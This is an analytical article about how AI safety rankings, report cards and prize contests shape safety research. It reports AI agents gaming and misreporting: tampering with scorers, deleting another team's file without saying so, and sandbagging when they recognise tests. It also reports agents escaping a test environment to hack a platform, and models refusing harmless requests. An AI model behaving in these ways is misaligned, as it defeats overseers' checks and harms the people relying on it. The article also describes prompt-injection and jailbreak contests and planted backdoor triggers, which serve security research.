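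Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has full editorial control, according to its press release *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, which IT Business Net carried in 2026. But it also tests models privately for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, which also makes AI models. Gray Swan has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It doesn't seem to have treated Nvidia leniently, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the AI reads. Attackers had a 94.3% chance of succeeding against the model within 15 different attacks, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

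*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating that puts AI agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Someone else might call that carelessness, which would need a different remedy.

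A model's score is its average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Behaviour in a single scenario could account for that gap, so a slightly different choice of scenarios might have changed the order. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, which is too far from the other three for one scenario to explain.

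The misuse scores need care for a different reason, because they give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the score is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once and a 95% chance of getting past Neon's. The two models look fairly similar on the first attempt, but neither looks safe against a persistent attacker. Real attempts aren't independent, but InternetUA also reports that Gray Swan found safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

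A single overall ranking would hide the fact that no company leads on everything. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the best results on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, but an older Google model did worst on cheating.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't repeat Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment by giving the same answers to a different scorer. Gray Swan could reduce this problem by using several scorers and publishing how much the rankings change between them. The cheating ranking includes 20 models, so Gray Swan could also publish how strongly its scores correlate with the models' general capabilities.

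### Does good behaviour on a test carry over?

Cawley's headline on the tracker quotes the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks "points to larger problems" where the stakes are higher. This view has some support. InternetUA mentions research from August in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

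A model that cheats on ordinary tasks has shown that it is willing to cheat. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. If so, a developer could improve its model's score, even unintentionally, without making the model safer in ordinary use.

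Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. The tracker is too new to show whether they will. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already held the top seven places in the cheating ranking when it opened, so the public ranking can't have caused their lead, though Gray Swan's earlier private tests might have contributed.

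### Grading companies

Rankings of companies have existed long enough to provide some evidence that companies respond to them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators with evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the published scores average the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

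| Company | Grade | Score | Change in grade since winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | none | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | down | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | none | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | up | yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | down | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | none | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | down | no |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | down | no |
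| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded before | no |

Only four of the 37 indicators are results from safety benchmarks. Most of the others concern what a company has published, promised or organised, such as its whistleblowing policy, its use of outside testers and its plan for controlling very capable AI. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

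The five companies that answered the survey also received the top five scores. Perhaps responsible companies are more willing to answer, or answering may raise the grade, since it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. Answering can't have a large effect in every case, because Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

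The index is openly meant to influence companies. A *Los Angeles Times* article about the winter 2025 edition reported that it aims to steer AI in a safer direction. Over the next six months, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, so the two editions aren't perfectly comparable, but one would expect more grades to have risen if companies were competing hard to improve them.

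Meta's improvement may not be a response to the index either. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will identify and manage severe risks. But it says that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Those deadlines seem at least as likely as a D grade to have prompted Meta's changes.

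The four highest-ranked companies all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of the industry's voluntary safety system. A ranking does little to prevent such a retreat, because the order stays the same if all the leaders retreat together. The grades should help, since the experts judge companies against a fixed standard, but Anthropic kept both its C+ and first place.

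### What a laboratory would do to raise its scores

A laboratory that cared only about these scores would start by training a more capable model. That would probably raise its results on MT-Bench, ETHICS and TruthfulQA without any safety research.

A laboratory that wanted to score well on tests of harmful answers would train its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear on published lists. It would have little reason to reduce the most severe harms first, or to look for risks that aren't on any list. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on all five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, because those benchmarks penalise only answers. Other benchmarks measure excessive refusal, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% depending on the benchmark.

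Gray Swan's rankings would direct safety research to better problems. To do well on private tests of cheating and prompt injection, a developer probably has to change how its model behaves in general. Customers also want agents that do the job properly and ignore hidden instructions, so companies would do some of this work without a ranking. They have less commercial reason to study how a model behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it, and the rankings would give them little reason to start.

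The AI Safety Index covers long-term dangers in an area it calls existential safety, where the highest grade was a D+. The published scores are consistent with giving each of the six areas equal weight. If the areas are weighted equally, a company that moved from a D to a B in information sharing would gain a third of a point overall. It could do much of this within months by publishing documents, signing voluntary codes and answering the survey. The same improvement in existential safety would add just as much to its score, but would require a convincing plan for controlling AI systems more capable than any that exist today.

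## Which safety problems attract competitions, and which do not?

Some safety problems are much easier to run a contest on than others, because a prize sponsor has to choose a task that entrants can attempt and somebody can judge. A report card such as the AI Safety Index, by contrast, can cover long-term dangers that nobody knows how to test.

The table lists 18 contests from 2017 to 2026 that were open to the public and had at least $30,000 in prizes. The sample comes from sponsors' announcements, entrants' write-ups and press coverage. It leaves out hackathons, which mostly offer less, and the Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes, which don't take entries. Some sums are what sponsors paid and others are what they offered. A dash marks a missing figure.

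| Date | Contest | Task | Prize money | Entries | What decides the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | AI Alignment Prize | Propose ideas on alignment | $60,000 | about 100 | Judges |
| 2022 | ELK prize | Propose a way to make an AI report what it knows | $274,000 | 197 | Judges looking for counterexamples |
| 2022 | Inverse Scaling Prize | Find tasks on which larger models do worse | $250,000 | — | Judges, using test results |
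| 2022 | ALTER prize | Advance the learning-theoretic agenda | $50,000 | — | Judges |
| 2022–23 | AI Alignment Awards | Work on goal misgeneralisation or corrigibility | $66,000 | 118 | Judges |
| 2023 | AI Worldviews Contest | Write about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it is | $225,000 | 135 | Judges |
| 2024 | Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship | Get chatbots past their safeguards | $40,000 | — | Successful attacks |
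| 2024–25 | SafeBench | Create a safety benchmark | $250,000 | — | Judges |
| 2025 | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | Make AI agents break their rules | $171,800 | almost 2,000 people | Successful attacks, speed |
| 2025 | Visual Vulnerabilities | Get past safeguards with images | $60,000 | — | Successful attacks |
| 2025 | OpenAI's Kaggle challenge | Find new flaws in one model | $500,000 | over 600 | Judges |
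| Results 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Hijack agents without the user noticing | $40,000 | 464 people | Successful attacks |
| 2026 | Jane Street's puzzle | Find hidden triggers in three models | $50,000 | — | A known answer, written reports |
| 2026 | White-Box Estimation Challenge | Estimate a neural network's average output | over $150,000 | — | Error score, plus judges |
| 2026 | Backdoor-recovery challenge | Find a hidden trigger | $51,200 | — | Whether the trigger works |
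| 2026 | Agents of Chaos | Manipulate AI agents in an online game | $100,000 | — | Play in the game |
| 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Hijack agents | $300,000 | — | Successful attacks |
| 2026–27 | Inter-AI Morality Prize | Study how AI systems treat one another | $32,500 | still open | Judges |

The six contests that opened before 2024 asked for theory, essays or test questions. Of the 12 since then, seven paid people to attack AI systems, and those seven account for about $1.2 million of the $1.75 million on offer. Without OpenAI's unusually large contest, attack contests would still make up 57% of the money.

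The sample includes only five of the 19 public contests that Gray Swan has run since September 2024, so it understates how common attack contests have become. It probably also misses more early contests than recent ones. For example, hackers were already competing to break language models at the DEF CON convention in 2023, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The shift towards attacks was therefore probably less sudden than the table suggests.

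### Why attacks are easy to judge

A single success proves that an attack works. If a shopping assistant is told never to sell a certain item and a contestant gets it to sell that item, a program can find the sale in the assistant's records. But failed attacks can't prove that the assistant is safe, however many there are. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be one in 1,000, and an attacker making 1,000 attempts a day would then succeed about once a day.

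This helps to explain why none of the 18 contests pays for a defence, although the two on hidden triggers could lead to better ways of detecting them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the paper on a tournament for university teams, describes one way to include defenders. Some teams built safer coding assistants and others attacked them in conversation, so each defence faced opponents who were trying to win. A defence can still win this kind of tournament because the attackers were weak.

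### What $171,800 paid for

Gray Swan's largest contest of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies paid for it. Contestants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which, in 44 scenarios such as getting an agent to reveal confidential records. Automated judges gave instant verdicts, and experts from the UK institute heard appeals.

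*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attempted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Gray Swan (2025) put the attack success rate at 1.5% for the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.5% for the least resistant, a version of Llama 3.3. Only 161 people won money, and the sponsors paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack.

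Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the prize pool among several leaderboards and bonuses.

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and scenario, with ties decided by speed |
| $45,000 | Each successful attack, through shared pools |
| $25,800 | Being first to break a model in every scenario released that week |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models refuse |
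| $5,000 | A newcomer's first successful attack |

Half of the prize money rewarded breadth across models and scenarios. A second attack on the same model in the same scenario earned no extra points, which stopped people from submitting many variations of one attack. This rule also gave them little reason to look for a second, unrelated weakness, which a developer would want to know about even after fixing the first.

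The top five contestants each finished with 924 successes, exactly 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, so they had probably broken nearly everything there was to break. Speed then decided their order. Ranking contestants by speed favours methods they already know, and once they reached the limit, they could gain no more points by exploring.

Rewarding quantity also encourages contestants to reuse one method. Suppose a contestant earns one point for each combination of model and scenario on which they succeed, and already has a method that works on 200. They spend a week finding a different method, which works on the same 200 and ten more. The week's work earns only ten points, even if the new method exposes a more serious flaw.

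Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found signs of such reuse in a later contest. One contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They also warn that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and that people who try the same strategy many times can distort the statistics about which strategies work. The data from such a contest are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

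The 2025 contest offered a weekly bonus of $300 per model to the first contestant to succeed in every scenario. This gave people a reason to work on the most resistant models, where the bonus was likely to remain unclaimed for longer. But it also gave them a reason to keep their methods secret, and the rules banned sharing until 30 days after the event.

The contest offered several kinds of prize, which reduced the influence of any single rule. The contestant who came fourth overall earned $9,262, more than the winner's $7,332. The $10,000 for needless refusals was only 6% of the pool, but it paid people to look for a fault that a contest only about attacks would miss. But the contest banned automated tools, so it could only reveal weaknesses that people can find by hand.

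### From one contest to the next

In the 2025 contest, attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena then focused on hidden attacks and added the requirement that the agent's final answer not reveal that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

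In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest website with its largest competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In another contest in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of those people succeeded at least once.

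The work has become harder and more technical. The best contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more expertise, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has responded by offering beginners' challenges and training certificates. A company that wants to keep running large contests may have to train its own contestants.

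Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these contests. It also runs private tests and contests for AI companies, and it invites top performers to join its paid work. Gray Swan tells contestants in *Proving Ground* that regular practice can build a record that gets them hired. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the UK institute's role in the 2025 judging gave contestants an independent route of appeal. But Gray Swan has more reason to run contests on faults that its customers want to fix than on dangers that no customer will pay to reduce.

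Other companies have similar motives. With *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike put up $100,000 for a contest that it says anyone who can type can play. Contests like this may teach people about AI security, but they are also good advertising.

The sponsors receive most of the data too. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Government institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones. Publishing the rest would help criminals, but without it outside researchers can do much less with the results than the sponsors can.

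### Paying for new flaws and new tests

OpenAI used judges instead of a running score for a contest it opened in August 2025. The contest offered $500,000 and targeted the smaller of two open-weight models released the same day (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*). It asked for "novel" vulnerabilities (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Teams of up to five people had 21 days to prepare one submission, and a panel from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners of $50,000 each (Turkmenportal, *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition*).

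Under these rules, 100 successes with a known method would be worth less than one new, well-explained finding. The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. Durner, one of the entrants chosen to present at the closing symposium, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that there were more than 600 submissions. Durner described results on leaks of private context and on models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Durner's favourite among the other projects examined the model's internals to find out why an attack worked. Gray Swan didn't pay for such explanations on its 2025 leaderboards.

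A panel can reward this kind of depth, but it has to read 600 reports. A novelty rule also gives contestants no reason to report a known attack that still works, however dangerous it is. By the time OpenAI had the findings, people had already downloaded the model. OpenAI could use the findings to improve later models, but it couldn't recall those copies.

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, paid for new tests instead of new attacks. It divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks, including tests of hacking ability, prompt injection, and whether a model can correctly answer questions about itself and its situation. A sponsor who pays for tests doesn't have to specify every safety problem in advance, because entrants choose what to measure. Judges can check whether a benchmark runs and whether its questions make sense, but they have a harder time telling whether a good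 score means that a model is safe.

A prize for benchmarks can influence research twice, first by paying for a benchmark and again when developers try to score well on it. It may therefore have more lasting effects, good or bad, than an attack contest. If a winning benchmark mostly measures general ability, the prize makes safetywashing easier.

### A puzzle with a known answer

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest with $50,000 in prizes to find hidden triggers in three language models. Each trigger was a kind of input that made a model behave very differently. According to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to prepare the models. Contestants also got a much smaller model to practise on.

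Jane Street reported after its contest that about 15 people had found the practice trigger and three had fully solved the first model, but nobody had fully solved the other two, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours.

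Although Jane Street knew the answers, contestants often couldn't tell whether they had found them. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced solutions for all three models. Jane Street's update listed several kinds of false positive, and even its own practice trigger worked on a wider range of inputs than the firm had intended.

The contest also shows how an answer key can narrow what counts as a discovery. tushard noticed that some harmless-looking changes to the first model's instructions repeatedly made it write less secure login code. This may have been ordinary sensitivity to wording, and it wasn't the trigger Jane Street wanted. But if the finding holds up, it should matter more than the Game of Life to someone using the model to write software.

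By contrast, entrants in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, announced in July 2026, could check their own answers, because the one exact sentence they had to find would visibly change the model's behaviour. The organisers committed to the answer cryptographically before the launch, so they couldn't alter it later. How easy a result is to verify therefore depends on how the sponsor designs the contest as well as on the research area.

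In both contests, somebody had planted the trigger. If a model became deceptive during ordinary training, there would be no known answer to check against, and a search that found nothing wouldn't prove that nothing was there. Contests like these can still reward useful methods. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an entrant spent about a month studying the models' outputs and internal activity. On the last day, the entrant switched to comparing the models' parameters with those of the original model and solved the first one. But that method requires the original model, which an investigator may not have.

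Recruitment may be another reason to choose this kind of problem. Jane Street wrote about a different puzzle in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* and told readers that anyone who could solve it had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. A difficult technical puzzle is a useful test of job candidates even if the solution has no other use.

### Delaney's ranking

In July 2026, Delaney argued that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when publicity is possible and helpful. Delaney then examined several areas of AI safety, looking mostly at how precisely a sponsor could define success in each.

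| Area | Delaney's assessment | Contests among the 18 | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying what AI chips are doing | Probably the best fit | 0 | none |
| AI control | In between | 0 | none |
| Interpretability | Some problems fit | 3 | about $250,000 |
| Alignment | Hard to specify | 4 | $450,000 |
| Policy | Probably a poor fit | 0 | none |
| Attacks on AI systems | Not ranked | 7 | $1.2 million |
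| New tests | Not ranked | 2 | $500,000 |
| Broad or conceptual questions | Not ranked | 2 | $257,500 |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. The three contests in the interpretability row are the two on hidden triggers and ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which could also count as alignment research.

The popularity of attack contests fits Delaney's conditions well. A sponsor couldn't have guessed that a lawyer from Melbourne would come first, a program can verify most successes, and breaking a famous chatbot makes a good news story. The lack of policy contests also fits them, although hackathons offer small prizes for policy work. ARC also moved in the direction Delaney recommends, from judging proposals in 2022 to measuring errors in 2026.

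Yet the table lists no contest in the area Delaney considers most promising. One prize Delaney suggests in this area is for equipment that would let a data centre run existing AI models but stop it from training new ones. A sponsor could specify the required cost and quality, or promise to buy a fixed number of devices.

The likely obstacle is cost. Almost anyone can try to fool a chatbot in an evening, but building a prototype for a data centre takes engineers, chips and perhaps a year of unpaid work. AI companies also gain directly from learning how their products fail, so they are natural sponsors for attack contests. A government might eventually want equipment that enforces a treaty, but no company has the same reason to pay for it today. Philanthropic money is most useful for problems that suit a prize but have no commercial sponsor, so Delaney's ranking is better as advice to a philanthropist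 than as a prediction of which contests will happen.

AI control is another candidate for a competition. Delaney proposes a contest to build a monitor from a weak model that reliably flags harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned one, within a fixed computing budget. This would partly address the lack of contests for defence. The organisers would need to change the attacks regularly to prevent overfitting.

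Delaney worries that a prize for a particular interpretability method could be out of date within a year. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a model's internal activity into understandable features, have already fallen out of favour. Jane Street avoided this problem by asking for the trigger and letting contestants choose their methods.

### A prize for a little-studied question

In late November 2026, Cambridge Digital Minds, a group at the University of Cambridge, announced the *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, a contest that fails Delaney's test of easy verification. The contest covers how AI systems will treat one another and how they should. Entrants might study whether AI agents cooperate, propose rules for societies of agents, or consider what one AI could owe another if both have welfare. The three prizes are worth $20,000, $10,000 and $2,500.

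Judges in the Cambridge Digital Minds competition will read entries without authors' names and assess their originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance to AI welfare or moral status. Even with a rubric, these qualities are harder to judge than whether an attack worked. This difficulty matters less if the aim is to attract people to a question rather than to buy a finished answer. Cambridge Digital Minds wants to bring new people into the field and has supplied a background paper for those unfamiliar with it.

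Two other rules make the prize more likely to lead to new work. Entries must not have been published before the call opened, which excludes old papers but not old drafts. Entrants can also ask for follow-on funding, with expected awards of $10,000 to $300,000 per project. An award at the top of that range would be more than nine times the total prize money, so the contest is also a way to find grant recipients.

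The deadline is 1 May 2027, so it is too early to know whether the prize will work. The best evidence would be that entrants from other fields are still studying relations between AI systems in 2029, including some who didn't win or receive a grant. Continued work by the winners alone would be weak evidence, because the follow-on grants could also explain it.

### Do contests follow existing interest?

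Prompt injection has attracted more prize money than almost any other safety problem, but researchers noticed it without them. Dziemian and colleagues trace the distinction between direct and indirect attacks to papers from 2022 and 2023. Microsoft's contest on hijacking an email assistant started before Gray Swan's agent contest. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the Microsoft contest's data, describes several defences that contestants faced. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) gives educating the wider community as one of the contest's aims.

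The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was also interested in agent hijacking before it worked with Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* refers to work the center had published a year earlier on better tests for hijacked agents. Meanwhile, companies were giving agents access to email, files and payments, which made the problem urgent with or without a prize.

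Still, a contest can change the research on a topic that is already popular. CAISI points out that fixed tests become outdated because real attackers keep adapting, and contestants adapt too. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its 2025 contest into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, which gave researchers more realistic attacks to test models against than they would otherwise have had. The prizes probably affected how people studied prompt injection more than whether they studied it.

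A survey of researchers provides a rough check on whether the most popular contest topics are also the most important. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 research areas by importance and by how likely research was to make progress. Tests for deception and for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge were near the top, along with the monitoring of AI agents.

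Contests cover these priorities unevenly. Gray Swan's contests include attempts to get weapons information from models, but its contest on deception in AI systems' reasoning had only $20,000 in prizes, too little to appear among the 18. None of the 18 pays for better monitoring. The specialists took the chance of progress into account, so these gaps can't exist simply because the problems are hopeless. But the 53 specialists are a small part of the field, and a different panel might have chosen other priorities.

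The evidence so far suggests that most contests strengthen existing interest, especially where a company wants the results. Researchers could measure this effect by using Jin and colleagues' method to match prompt injection with other kinds of attack that attracted no large contest. The spread of AI agents might explain part of any difference, however.

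## How do prizes and rankings affect the way results are presented?

Contests and rankings both single out a winner, so they produce claims short enough for a headline. The 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize is a good test of whether such claims last, because other researchers soon tried all its winning entries on a larger model.

Language models usually get better at a task when developers make them bigger and train them on more text. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern they called "inverse scaling". They hoped that such tasks would show where training teaches models to behave in ways people don't want. With money from Open Philanthropy, they offered $250,000 in prizes: one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

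Each entrant to the Inverse Scaling Prize submitted at least 300 questions with answers, a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an argument that the failure mattered. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) lists six judging criteria: how steadily performance fell as models grew, how many model families showed the fall, how important the task was, how novel it was, how well the questions covered it, and whether someone else could reproduce the result from a description. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so an entry that only exploited quirks of GPT-3 would probably fail.

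The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, more than 80 of them unique. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prize. They paid out $55,000, or 22% of the pool. They explained that for many of the tasks, the evidence that failure would matter in the real world wasn't convincing enough.

That was a useful check on the entrants, because the rules had asked them to argue for the importance of their own entries. One winning task inserted the word "not" into ordinary quiz questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of …?" Larger models tended to answer "dog", as if the "not" were missing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that such a model would be hard to control, because telling it to avoid a side effect might make that side effect more likely. This is possible, but errors on quiz questions are far from enough to show it.

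### The same tasks on larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose again as the models grew, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on only four. Results for GPT-4 on six of the tasks came out in 2023.

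| Task | What the model had to do | Trend on PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | 100% |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | U-shaped | almost perfect |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a new ending | U-shaped | worse than chance |
| NeQA | Notice the word "not" | U-shaped | — |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes | U-shaped | — |
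| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped | — |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | rising | almost perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Pick out information that is actually new | falling | good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | falling | mixed |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | falling | — |
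| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | falling | — |

Hindsight Neglect shows how a trend might reverse. The model sees ten example bets in which every good bet happens to win and every bad one happens to lose, then has to judge a bad bet that won. Small models guess. Medium-sized models seem to apply the rule that a winning bet was the right decision, so they do worse than guessing. A larger model can work out the odds. Wei and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for all the reversals, but they call it speculative and didn't test it.

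The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, three of the four falling trends became U-shaped and the other became flat. The first version of their paper had used modified prompts, which they later replaced with the contest's exact wording.

McKenzie and colleagues accepted that many of the trends had reversed, and said their contest had helped to reveal this. They also pointed out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks (Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction). They weren't sure that GPT-4 belonged in the same series as the earlier GPT models, whose scores on Hindsight Neglect had fallen. Wei and colleagues agreed that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a model has mastered the task.

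### Did the name promise too much?

"Inverse scaling" was a mostly fair description of the models available in 2022. Most of the winning trends held across most families of models, and human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers on every task. But the term was a poor guide to how larger models would perform. Eight of the 11 trends have reversed or failed to appear in at least one later model, counting GPT-4's good result on Into the Unknown.

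The judging criteria probably made the overstatement more likely. For the grand prize, performance had to fall at every step, and a "very bumpy" trend counted against an entry. A task on which models got worse and then recovered would have made a weaker entry, although this pattern turned out to describe most of the winners better. A sponsor who names a prize after a result will attract entries that look like that result. A neutral name, such as "surprising scaling", might have attracted the U-shaped cases too.

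One winning task, Modus Tollens, also had a flaw that made its result look more dramatic. The correct answer to every question was "Yes". Smaller models in most families scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a growing preference for "No" on questions of this type could produce the same fall, even though it looks like a collapse in logical ability.

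The contest was still useful because it showed that a trend in small models can reverse in large ones, which matters to anyone using small models to forecast danger. It also drew early attention to prompt injection, on which models first improved with size and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues thought this trend was one of the most likely to continue. Prompt injection remained a problem, although the 2022 task measured only how much probability a model gave to the correct next word, not whether anyone could hijack an agent.

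### Why winners look better than they are

Even in an honest contest, the winning result tends to overstate how good the entry is, because the entry that comes first has usually been lucky as well as good. Economists describe a related problem in auctions, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

In a hypothetical contest like this one, 80 entries each compare a small and a large model on 300 questions with two possible answers. Both models guess, so no entry has found a real effect. The difference between their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points. The average entry will show no difference. But if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of the 80 entries will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. The winner will therefore show the large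 model doing about ten points worse, even though the expected difference on fresh questions is zero.

Testing each entry on more questions would shrink the imaginary winner's effect, to about five points with the 1,000 questions the organisers recommended. Reducing the number of entries helps less than one might expect, because the best of ten would still score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance.

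This kind of luck can't explain the actual winners. Some of their scores fell by far more than ten points, and the organisers had checked them on models the entrants couldn't use. Contests with a single round of judging have no such check. If the real differences between 80 entries are as large as the judges' errors, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average entry will be luck. A press release that repeats the winning score will then overstate the quality of the work, even if it reports the score accurately.

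### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Outsiders can at least find out how many people entered a contest, but a developer on a leaderboard may be able to make many attempts and show only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 developers and concluded that Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then known, let some developers test several versions of a model privately, publish the score of the one they preferred and withhold the rest. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any.

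To see what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is pure noise, and is about what one would expect from the Arena's own margins of error, which were about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a score was about 11 points. A developer who entered 27 identical copies could therefore expect the best to score about 22 points too high. On the Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of votes against its rival, so the difference matters little to users. But it could move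 a model up several places in the ranking, and companies announce their model's place.

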